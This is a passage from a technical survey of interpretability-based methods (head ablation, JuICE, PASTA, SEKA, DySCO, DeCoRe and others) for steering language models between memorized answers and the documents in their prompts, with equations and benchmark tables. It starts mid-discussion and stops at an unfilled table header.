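The drop from 0.24 to 0.14 probably means that removing at least one of the heads ranked fourth to tenth, along with the others, lowered the memorized answer's probability. Diminishing returns can't explain the drop, because the probability would keep rising if each removal raised the memorized answer's logit relative to every other token, even by less each time. Removing that head may have looked helpful by chance, since the ranking used few prompts. Or the effect of removing it may have changed once the other heads were gone, which is how Li and colleagues explain the result. Removing an early head changes the input to every later layer, and some heads switch between raising the memorized answer and raising the document's answer when their input changes.

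Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an exact way to write this dependence. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the logits from removing head A or head B alone. Removing both gives

$$\delta_{AB} = \delta_A + \delta_B + I_{AB}$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the part that neither separate measurement can detect. With ten heads there are ten single effects and 1,013 interaction terms, covering every pair, triple and larger group. A ranking of single heads measures only the first ten.

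### How later layers make up for a missing head

One well-studied interaction is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and some feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The prompts contained no false statements, so the experiment shows self-repair in ordinary recall but doesn't test it in knowledge conflicts.

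Individual heads can have backups too. Gong and colleagues used prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name, but removing all three lowered its lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In another test, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the likely backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. The lead then fell sharply, so the backups had made up for much of the loss by changing their outputs when the main heads were removed.

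Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already at work before anyone removes anything. They had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. Each later part $r$ contributed

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

to the verdict. Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the part opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each part's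 range.

If this account is right, self-repair should be fairly predictable, but Rushing and Nanda found it so noisy that they doubted it had a single mechanism. They studied ordinary text, while Ahmad and colleagues mostly studied one narrow task and parts whose weights already linked them to words for truth and falsity. The straight-line relationship may therefore describe only some of the compensation. It also flattened out when the signal went beyond full reversal, and steering methods often use scaling factors large enough to do this.

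Amplification can meet similar resistance. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. When they scaled up a layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, and it began to weaken only when they more than doubled the output. This might be one reason steering often needs large factors. But they scaled whole layers, and feed-forward blocks did most of the reversing, so the result applies only indirectly to amplifying a few heads.

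Self-repair pulls a model back towards its original answer. This explains why removing ten heads might achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, but it doesn't so easily explain why removing ten achieves less than removing three. That would require later parts of the model to overcorrect, as Rushing and Nanda sometimes observed, or the extra heads to become useful once the first ones were gone.

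### The JuICE algorithm

Li and colleagues designed their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), to avoid such cancellation. It can steer a model towards memory or towards the context. It first selects heads:

1. Take four examples with a known desired answer. To favour memory, present each one without a conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict.
2. For each head in turn, add a multiple of its output to itself, and record the change in the probability of the desired answer's first token. Positive multiples amplify the head, and negative ones weaken or reverse it.
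3. Add up the changes separately for each type of conflict. Discard any head with a negative total for any type.
4. Rank the remaining heads by their combined total. Keep the top five in smaller models or the top ten in larger ones. Make one list of heads to amplify and another of heads to weaken.

It then processes each new prompt twice:

1. Run the unmodified model and save the outputs of the selected heads.
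2. Run the model again and add a multiple $\beta$ of each saved output to that head's new output. One positive value of $\beta$ applies to the heads to amplify and one negative value to the heads to weaken.

The researchers chose the values of $\beta$ on separate validation examples, so the method needs more labelled data than the four examples suggest. They also tested a one-run version called JuNE ("Just Run Once"), which uses the same procedure to select heads but scales their outputs directly. If $h^{(1)}$ is a head's output in the unmodified run and $h^{(2)}$ its output while the other changes are in force, the two versions replace it with

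$$\text{JuNE: } (1+\beta)\,h^{(2)} \qquad\qquad \text{JuICE: } h^{(2)} + \beta\,h^{(1)}$$

The first head that the method changes has the same old and new outputs, so JuNE and JuICE have the same effect on it. They differ for later heads, because the earlier changes alter those heads' inputs. At $\beta = -1$, JuNE sets a later head's output to zero, while JuICE leaves the difference between its new and old outputs.

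The old output might be the better one to use because the selection step scored each head by adding a multiple of its output in an otherwise unmodified model. JuICE adds a multiple of that same kind of output, whereas JuNE scales an output that the selection step never tested. Gong and colleagues held the backups at their saved values, but JuICE lets all parts of the model respond to its changes, so it does not prevent self-repair.

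### Two heads that should not both go

Li and colleagues used a two-layer transformer to show how one head can serve both sources. The same model shows how two removals that each help alone can fail when combined. Its second head recalls the memorized answer and also copies the document's answer, guided by marks from the first head. In the earlier example with 12 tokens and a little-known country, the document's answer had a logit of 1.47 and the memorized answer had 0.81. We now want the model to give the memorized answer.

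Removing the first head deletes the marks, so the copyable answer gets no more attention than any filler word. The logits become

$$\ell_{\text{copy}} = \frac{C_3}{e^{C_2} + T - 1} = 0.29, \qquad \ell_{\text{recall}} = \frac{e^{C_2} C_4}{e^{C_2} + T - 1} = 1.19$$

Removing only the second head sets both logits to zero, which erases the document's lead of 0.66. Each removal therefore favours memory relative to the document, so ranking heads by the gap between the two answers would select both.

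| Intervention | Document's answer | Memorized answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 0.81 | Document's answer |
| Remove the first head | 0.29 | 1.19 | Memorized answer |
| Remove the second head | 0 | 0 | A guess |
| Remove both in one run | 0 | 0 | A guess |
| Subtract both saved outputs in a second run | −1.18 | 0.38 | Memorized answer |

Once the first head is removed, the second mostly recalls the memorized answer, so removing it too deletes the answer we want. JuICE instead keeps the second head's new output (0.29 for the document's answer and 1.19 for the memorized one) and subtracts its old output (1.47 and 0.81). The result favours the memorized answer, which also scores higher than the filler words, with their logits at about 0.09. Li and colleagues prove this for a model in which copying dominates much more strongly, but the steps are the same.

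However, removing only the first head does even better, with a logit of 1.19 for the memorized answer instead of 0.38. The second run makes up for a poor choice of heads. We could also avoid the problem by removing the first head and then rescoring the second, much as Gong and colleagues do to find backups. Li and colleagues don't compare JuICE with a method that rescores the heads after each removal. The comparison would be useful because such a method would take more work to set up but need only one run per prompt.

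### Following the context on five test sets

To make models follow the context, Li and colleagues chose heads using Proverb Ending, one of four tasks in MemoTrap. They then tested six models on all four tasks and on NQ-Swap. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in per cent. The PH3 column shows results for the version that chose heads using 200 examples. The version that used four examples averaged 45.1.

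| Test set | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | JuNE (one run) | JuICE (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 18.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 35.3 |
| Hate Speech Ending | 51.2 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| History of Science QA | 72.9 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Proverb Ending | 24.5 | 33.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 75.4 |
| Proverb Translation | 50.1 | 54.1 | 63.6 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Average | 43.4 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 |

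JuICE had the highest average in all six models. But much of its lead comes from Proverb Ending, the task used to choose the heads. In Llama 3, that task alone supplies 51 of the 117 points that JuICE gained across the five sets. PH3 and JuNE also chose their heads on it, while context-aware decoding selects no heads and so had no such advantage. Leaving Proverb Ending out gives a fairer comparison:

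| Model | Context-aware decoding, other four sets | PH3, other four sets | JuNE, other four sets | JuICE, other four sets | Context-aware decoding, NQ-Swap only | JuICE, NQ-Swap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 54.6 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.4 | 47.7 | 52.2 | 64.1 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 45.0 | 50.6 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 27.4 |
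| Phi-2 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 43.9 | 46.4 | 37.0 | 13.0 |

JuICE still leads in four models, but context-aware decoding beats it in Phi-2, and both context-aware decoding and PH3 beat it in StableLM 2. (The 45.0 for OLMo is doubtful. On all four MemoTrap tasks, the published scores for context-aware decoding are identical to those for a simple instruction, which suggests a copying error.)

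NQ-Swap matters most for context faithfulness because it is the only one of the five sets in which the model answers from a passage instead of following an instruction. Across the six models, context-aware decoding averages 40.1% on NQ-Swap and JuICE averages 35.6%. JuICE is well ahead on Llama 2, and the two are nearly tied on Gemma and Llama 3. On the other three models, context-aware decoding leads by 11 to 24 points. The overall averages overstate how well JuICE makes models follow documents.

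### What the second run adds

JuNE and JuICE select heads in the same way and both tune their scaling factors, so comparing them is a reasonable way to test the second run. Across all five sets, the second run raised average accuracy by 13 to 18 points in Gemma and the two Llama models and by 8 in StableLM 2, but by only 2 in OLMo and 1 in Phi-2. Excluding Proverb Ending, the gains shrink to about 12 points in Llama 2, 5 to 6 in Gemma and Llama 3, and at most 2.4 in the other models.

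Proverb Ending shows the clearest signs of cancellation. In Gemma, each selected head had helped on examples from this task, yet scaling them together in one run raised accuracy only from 26.5% to 26.8%. Using two runs raised it to 74.6%. In OLMo, one run did about as well as two (63.3% and 63.0%), so whether individually helpful changes cancel out seems to depend on the model.

In five of the 30 combinations of model and test set, JuNE scored exactly the same as the unmodified model. The tuning may have chosen a factor of zero in those cases, which was allowed. This would mean that no single-run scaling of the selected heads helped on the validation examples.

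The second run helped more consistently when Li and colleagues steered models towards memory. They chose the heads using only facts about capital cities and tested them on six kinds of fact. On coherent conflicts, JuICE beat JuNE in every model, by 3 to 21 points on average. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.2% without intervention to 52.7% with JuNE's single run and 73.4% with JuICE's two. They also combined increasing numbers of individually helpful heads, as in the earlier test that gave 0.24 with three heads and 0.14 with ten. They report unstable results with one run but consistently good results with two. This makes it less likely that the earlier drop came only from heads that had looked helpful by chance.

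The size of the effect still depended on the prompt wording. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the intervention, accuracy on coherent conflicts fell from 84.7% to 70.7% in Llama 3, but only from 73.4% to 70.5% in Gemma. Both unmodified models scored below 3% on the reworded prompts.

### Conflicts within a model's own memory

JuICE has also been tested on conflicts that involve no document. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about where they had studied or worked. They then asked each model for the disputed fact and tried to switch it from one trained answer to the other. They repeated the experiment with real facts from DynamicQA, which they paired with altered versions before training.

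For each prompt, the researchers found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. One intervention set the heads behind the unwanted answer to zero. JuICE instead amplified the heads behind the desired answer by a factor of 5. The researchers also tried both methods after dropping heads that contributed strongly to both answers, which left about 5 to 14 heads on average. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

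| Model | Invented people: zeroing, all 30 → filtered | Invented people: JuICE, all 30 → filtered | DynamicQA: JuICE, all 30 → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 → 66.9 | 96.0 → 98.3 | 77.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 → 84.0 | 91.5 → 98.8 | 57.3 → 73.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 → 99.4 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 68.4 → 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 → 81.7 | 83.9 → 97.0 | 48.3 → 55.5 |

With the invented people, zeroing fewer heads worked better in all four models. In OPT-2.7B, zeroing all 30 heads switched less than half of the answers, while zeroing only the 14 or so that remained after filtering switched nearly all of them. Some heads support both answers, so zeroing them also removes support for the desired one, which is another way helpful and harmful effects can cancel. On DynamicQA, however, filtering made zeroing slightly or substantially less successful in every model. Pham and colleagues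 found fewer specialized heads there and suggest that the competing answers had already appeared in many other contexts during the models' original training.

These results don't show that the second run helped. JuICE amplified support for one answer while zeroing removed support for the other, and no one-run test amplified the same heads. The researchers also picked the heads separately for each prompt, using the answer they wanted the model to give. Someone asking about a document would not have that answer in advance.

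## Can a model be made to attend more to its documents?

A person who supplies a document may not know the answer to their question, but they can usually point to the text that should contain it. Attention reweighting makes chosen heads attend more to that text.

More attention to a document does not guarantee a more faithful answer, because some heads attend to the document's answer and then lower its logit. Researchers have also tested several of the methods only on finding facts in long texts, where the model has no memorized answer that it could give instead.

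### Changing attention before and after the softmax

Let $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ be the score that the softmax turns into the attention weight $A_{ij}$. Suppose we want to emphasize a set of tokens $D$ by a factor $\beta$. One way is to add a bias to their scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(z_{ij} + b_j), \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} \log \beta & \text{if } j \in D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

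Another is to multiply their weights after the softmax and renormalize, which means dividing every weight by the new total:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{\beta_j A_{ij}}{\sum_k \beta_k A_{ik}}, \qquad \beta_j = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } j \in D \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two formulas give the same result, because the softmax exponentiates each score and $e^{z + \log\beta} = \beta e^z$. If the chosen tokens start with a share $s$ of the head's attention, their new share is

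$$s' = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

When $\beta$ is 10, a document that holds 20% of a head's attention therefore gets $2/2.8$, or about 71%. The rest of the prompt falls from 80% to 29%. When $\beta$ is 100, the document gets 96%.

Some methods skip the renormalization. The weights in this example then add up to 2.8, so the head passes on ten times as much from the document and the same amount as before from everything else. Skipping renormalization also removes the upper limit of 1 on each weight.

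Multiplying the score by 10 before the softmax is a different operation. It replaces $e^z$ with $e^{10z}$, so its effect depends on the score's size and sign. The table shows this for a one-token document that always starts with 20% of the attention.

| Token's score before the softmax | Share after multiplying the weight by 10 and renormalizing | Share after multiplying the score by 10 |
|---|---|---|
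| 1.0 | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 38% |
| 0 | 71% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 71% | 0.3% |

A negative score becomes more negative, so the head almost stops attending to the token it was supposed to favour. The attention weights alone don't show when this will happen, because adding the same constant to all of a head's scores leaves its weights unchanged. Two heads can therefore have identical weights on a prompt even if one gives the document positive scores and the other gives it negative scores.

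### Emphasizing text that a user has marked

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which emphasizes any part of the prompt that a user marks. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and renormalizes, which has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 and renormalizing. The researchers decided against adding a constant to the weights because it would flatten the differences between marked tokens. If a head gives two marked tokens weights of 0.15 and 0.05, multiplication keeps the ratio at 3 to 1, whereas adding 1 to each gives 1.15 and 1.05, which are nearly equal.

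PASTA selects heads by steering each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and keeping those that rank highly on all four. In LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 of the 1,024 heads worked best. Steering all the heads did worse on a formatting task than steering none, probably because the model then got too little information from the rest of the prompt. GPT-J had a similar problem even with selected heads. When PASTA emphasized an instruction to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured format, the share of validly formatted answers rose from 29% to 92%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%.

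One of the four tasks uses CounterFact prompts that give an old fact and then a conflicting new one, for example that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player. The user marks the new fact, and the score is the share of prompts on which the new answer is more probable than the old one. PASTA raised it from 58.5% to 99.6% in LLaMA-7B and from 42.1% to 98.6% in GPT-J. Heads chosen using only the other three tasks worked about as well, scoring 98.8% and 99.5% respectively.

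But this conflict is easier than most, because the prompt contains both answers in separate places and the user has marked the right one. In the Poland prompt, a single false statement contains both "London" and "Poland". Jin and colleagues found that the model draws the memorized answer, "Warsaw", partly from the country's name in that statement. If a head gives "Poland" a weight of 0.15 and "London" 0.05, marking the whole sentence increases both weights but keeps their ratio at 3 to 1, so it could strengthen "Warsaw" as well. Marking only "London" would avoid this, but the user would first have to know the document's answer.

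A newer method, SEKA, works on the keys instead of the attention weights, which makes it compatible with fast attention code. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, gave a model the same text with relevant and irrelevant questions and recorded how each head's keys changed. From these they learned a matrix $P$ that picks out the directions most associated with relevance. In its simplest form, the method changes the key of each marked token and so adds a bias to its score:

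$$k_j' = k_j + g P k_j, \qquad z_{ij}' = z_{ij} + \frac{g\, q_i^\top P k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The gain $g$ sets the strength. PASTA gives every marked token the same boost, whereas here the boost also depends on how well the token matches the query. SEKA applies the change only in heads whose keys shifted clearly with the relevance of the question. The researchers reran PASTA's CounterFact test on newer models, with these results:

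| Model | Unmodified | Asterisks around the new fact | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

PASTA helped every model, but within each family its score was lower for the larger models. SEKA scored 98% or above with every model. The last column is a control that keeps SEKA's choice of heads but replaces the learned directions with random ones. This lowered the score by only 3 to 4 points in three of the models, so the learned directions contributed little there, but in Gemma3-12B they were essential. Random directions may work because they preserve, on average, a fixed fraction of the match between query and key, in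 which case the control would roughly multiply the marked tokens' scores by a number slightly above 1.

Li, Niu and colleagues also tested emphasis when it isn't clear which text to emphasize. They gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. The unmodified models did worst when that passage was in the middle. Emphasizing roughly the 5th to 25th passages with SEKA reversed the pattern, making the middle the best position, but emphasizing all 30 made the models' weakness in the middle slightly worse. PASTA generally did worse than no intervention, whether it emphasized the middle passages or all of them. Emphasis seems to help mainly by distinguishing useful text from the rest of the prompt, so someone or something has to find the useful text first.

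### Letting the model choose the text

In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the marking with a method called AutoPASTA. It first prompts the model to write out the sentence most useful for answering the question. A small separate model then finds the most similar sentence in the passage, in case the first model copied it inaccurately. While the first model answers, AutoPASTA subtracts $\log 100$ from the scores of all tokens outside that sentence in the selected heads.

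The tests used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. With the method, Llama-3-70B's exact-match score was 8.99% higher on average than when the model wrote out the key sentence and then read it in a second prompt. So changing the attention improved the score beyond what identifying the right sentence did. However, neither dataset replaces the answers in its passages with different ones, so the model could still have answered correctly from memory.

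One of their examples involves a natural conflict. Asked when the Continental Congress voted to adopt the Declaration of Independence, Vicuna-7B answered July 4, 1776. With the key sentence highlighted, it answered July 2, the passage's date for Congress's resolution asserting independence. The dataset counts July 2 as correct, although Congress voted for independence that day and adopted the Declaration on July 4. The highlighting evidently made the model use a date from the passage, but perhaps not the one that answers the question.

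A single marked sentence may not be enough when the model has to reason through several steps. DySCO, the method that Ye and colleagues built on query-focused retrieval heads, chooses the text again for every token the model generates:

1. Run the model up to its middle layers and average the attention of the retrieval heads. Blend this with the average from earlier steps, so that the choice does not jump around.
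2. Rank the tokens by this average and keep the smallest group that holds 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. Add $\log\beta$ to the scores of these tokens in every head of the model, and run it in full to generate the next token.

With inputs of 128,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents. Two variants of DySCO show where the gains come from. One averages the attention of random heads instead of retrieval heads, and the other chooses the tokens once and keeps them. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores.

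| Method | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Following a path, 16,000 tokens | Multiple-choice questions, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Random heads | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Tokens chosen once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

Choosing the text at each step matters most when the model must follow a path through a list of connections, where the relevant line changes with every step. On LongBench v2, randomly chosen heads gave almost half the gain. Ye and colleagues suggest that even these heads carry a weak signal about which text is relevant.

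None of these tests uses a document that contradicts the model's memory. The path task can't be answered from memory, because the connections exist only in the prompt. DySCO also chooses what to emphasize from everything in the context so far, including the question and the model's own reasoning. In a conflict, it might emphasize "Poland" in the question as strongly as "London" in the document.

*SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to long texts by scaling the outputs of heads. It does not change the attention weights, despite its full name, "Scaling to Emphasize Attention for Long-context retrieval". The researchers asked LongChat-7B to find a number on a given line of a long list and pruned one head at a time. Accuracy rose or fell by up to about 20 points, depending on the head. On lists of 31,000 tokens, scaling all the harmful heads by 0.9 raised accuracy from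 32% to 56%, and it rose further when the helpful heads were also scaled by 1.1.

SEAL learns these factors by training on 50 made-up examples in the same format as the test. With one factor per head, LongChat-7B's accuracy on the longest lists rose from 32% to 80%. With a separate factor for each number in a head's output, it rose to 88%. General knowledge barely changed; the per-head version scored 42.3% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 42.5% before. These results show that a few small adjustments can improve lookup. But the numbers in the lists are random and the model can't have memorized them, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would prefer the text to a competing memory.

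### When more attention makes a model less faithful

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, attending more to the document's answer can make the model less likely to give it. *Competition of Mechanisms* provides the clearest case, using prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The heads that most favour "Apple" are copy-suppressing heads, which attend to "Google" and lower its logit. The researchers multiplied these heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by 5, after the softmax and without renormalizing.

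| Model | Heads changed | Memorized answer preferred, before | Memorized answer preferred, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 30% | 50% |

The GPT-2 intervention changed two of the 33,264 attention weights computed for a prompt. Both models attended more to the document's answer but gave it less often. Removing the two GPT-2 heads had the opposite effect, lowering the share of memorized answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Making the model follow its document would therefore require weakening these heads, even though they attend closely to the document.

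The lack of renormalization probably matters here. If a head already gives "Google" a weight of 0.6, multiplying by 5 gives 3.0, so the head subtracts five times as much from the logit of "Google". With renormalization, the weight would rise only to 0.88. When a head attends mostly to one token, multiplying that token's weight without renormalizing is close to scaling the head's whole output.

This result also raises a concern about DySCO, which boosts the chosen tokens in every head. Some of those heads may suppress copying, and the boost would strengthen them too. PASTA is less likely to have this problem because it steers only the heads where steering improved performance.

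### Boosting the heads behind document answers

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for two circuits (sets of connected components), one for answering from a document and one for answering from memory. They had a language model write 1,000 passages about known facts and made two versions of each. In one version, they replaced the real answer with a similar one, so that a passage says, for example, that Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, is in Africa. In the other, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model answering the question has to rely on memory.

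Path patching identified components whose replacement made the model's original answer unlikely. Replacing about 10 heads was enough to bring the average probability of the document's answer below 0.05. Memorized answers depended on more than 30 heads and relied more on feed-forward blocks.

The circuits for answering from the document and from memory share a fair number of heads, although Basu and colleagues conclude that they overlap little. Of the 14 heads listed for document answers in each model, 3 are also on the memory list in Vicuna-7B, 4 in Phi-3 and 6 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, head 7 of layer 31 ranks first for memory and third for the document. The circuits are different, but boosting one will often affect the other.

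To make the model answer from the document instead of its memory, Basu and colleagues modified the three most important attention layers of the document circuit. In every head of those layers, they multiplied the passage's largest attention score by 10 before the softmax. If that score is 2, it becomes 20, and the head will usually attend almost entirely to that token. If all the passage's scores are negative, the multiplication makes the largest one more negative, so the head attends less to the token it was meant to favour. Basu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

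The model then answered from the passage on 92% of the questions. Disabling the main feed-forward blocks of the memory circuit instead gave 68%. But a dash had replaced the answer in these passages, so answering from the passage presumably meant producing the dash. The experiment shows that attention can force a model to copy even a useless token, but not that the model would accept "Africa" over a strong memory of Antarctica.

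For the realistic tests, they used an attention head to choose a hint for the prompt, rather than reweighting attention. One head in the document circuit usually attends to the sentence with the answer, so they extracted the sentence it attended to and showed it to the model as a hint. Accuracy rose by up to 9% on datasets including NQ-Swap, where the passages do contradict the original answers.

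### Attended to but not used

That head kept attending to the altered word even when the model answered from memory. In such cases, the model may already be attending to the right word, so increasing that attention might not help much.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, found a similar pattern in ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. They studied answers by Llama-2-7B that human annotators had checked against accurate retrieved passages. For each head, they took the tenth of the passage's tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely these resembled the word the model was generating:

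$$E_n^h = \cos\!\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L,\; x_n^L\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of most-attended tokens, $x^L$ is a vector after the last layer, and $n$ is the current position. The score was higher on average for faithful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. A low score can mean that a head attended to the wrong text, or that it attended to the right text and the model didn't use it. After further analysis, Sun and colleagues concluded that the second was more common. Unfaithful answers also came with larger contributions from late feed-forward blocks.

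Sun and colleagues' remedy, AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"), strengthens the contributions of attention heads that tend to copy and weakens those of the late feed-forward blocks associated with unfaithful answers, without changing the attention weights. They report that this made LLaMA models more truthful. But they distinguish unfaithful answers from knowledge conflicts, because either can occur without the other.

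Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant Context Anchoring*, started from the same idea and tested it directly on conflicts. They propose that heads find the document's answer but that the signal they pass on is too weak to compete with what the feed-forward blocks add. Their method enlarges the value vectors of matching tokens in the document:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, \lambda_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = 1 + \gamma \ln\!\left(1 + e^{z_{ij}}\right)$$

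With $\gamma$ at 0.04, a token with a score of 5 gets a factor of 1.20, and a token with a score of −5 gets almost exactly 1. A negative score therefore can't reverse the effect, which can happen when a method multiplies the score itself. The result is identical to multiplying the attention weights by $\lambda$ without renormalizing, although Zhao and colleagues stress that the weights stay the same. Unlike earlier methods, this one gives a small boost that depends on how well each token matches.

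The table shows exact-match scores on NQ-Swap at several strengths.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 60.6 | 76.1 |
| 0.02 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| 0.04 | 64.5 | 77.2 |
| 0.05 | 64.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.08 | 62.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 58.4 | 73.5 |
| 0.12 | 52.1 | 68.2 |

A moderate boost made answers more faithful, but only by 4 points in the smaller model and 1.4 in the larger one. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have chosen $\gamma$ using the same scores. Still, every strength up to 0.08 beat the unmodified model. The larger model gained far more on MemoTrap, rising from 66.5% to 77.4%, although that test mostly measures whether a model follows instructions instead of repeating familiar wordings.

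At strengths above 0.08, both models fell below their starting scores and their text became much less fluent. The simplest explanation is that high strengths disrupt the models generally. The method also enlarges the signal in heads that suppress copying, which could make the models follow the document less even at low strengths. Leaving those heads out would test this. The researchers compared their method only with the unmodified models, so we don't know whether it works better than context-aware decoding or a one-sentence instruction.

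A boost that is always on also affects prompts with no conflict to resolve. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) proposes predicting conflicts first, using a small classifier trained on how each head divides its attention between the context and the answer generated so far. If the classifier predicts little conflict, the model generates text as usual. Otherwise, the method pushes the answer towards the context. However, heads can attend to the right text even while the model answers from memory, so the classifier would have to detect subtler signs than a lack of attention to the document.

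## Can copying heads be used in decoding or training instead?

Pruning the heads that copy from a document makes a model less faithful to it, but the damaged model is useful as an example of what to avoid. Some methods run it alongside the intact model and move the final scores away from the damaged model's. Others collect its bad answers and train the intact model not to give them.

### Moving away from a model that copies badly

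Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, rank heads by their copying score on needle-in-a-haystack tests and prune the top 10 to 100 in a second copy of the model. Both copies read the whole prompt, including the document. The method then chooses each next token $x$ from

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x) - \alpha \log p_{\text{pruned}}(x)\big]$$

Context-aware decoding has the same form, but it subtracts a run without the document. DeCoRe doesn't have to remove anything from the prompt, so it also works on tests such as MemoTrap, where there is no separate document.

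With only two possible answers, let $g$ be the logarithm of $P(\text{London})/P(\text{Warsaw})$. The formula becomes

$$g = g_{\text{intact}} + \alpha\,(g_{\text{intact}} - g_{\text{pruned}})$$

so "London" gains if pruning the copying heads made it less likely relative to "Warsaw". The strength $\alpha$ can be a constant, or it can equal the entropy of the intact model's prediction:

$$\alpha = -\sum_x p_{\text{intact}}(x)\log p_{\text{intact}}(x)$$

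Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and near zero when one token has almost all of it. The rule is meant to correct the model more when it is uncertain, because uncertain answers are more often wrong. The table applies it to two invented cases. In both, pruning cuts the odds of "London" to a sixth.

| | Undecided model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| P(London), intact | 0.40 | 0.05 |
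| P(London), pruned | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Entropy, used as $\alpha$ | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| P(London), after the contrast | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The rule switches the undecided model's answer but barely affects the confident model, which would need an $\alpha$ of about 1.65 to switch. This is a weakness for context faithfulness, because a model that is confident in its memorized answer needs correction most.

The next table gives results for the Llama 3 models. The XSum figures are factKB scores, which automatically measure whether a summary is factually consistent with its news article.

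| Test and model | Unmodified | DeCoRe, fixed $\alpha$ | DeCoRe, entropy | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
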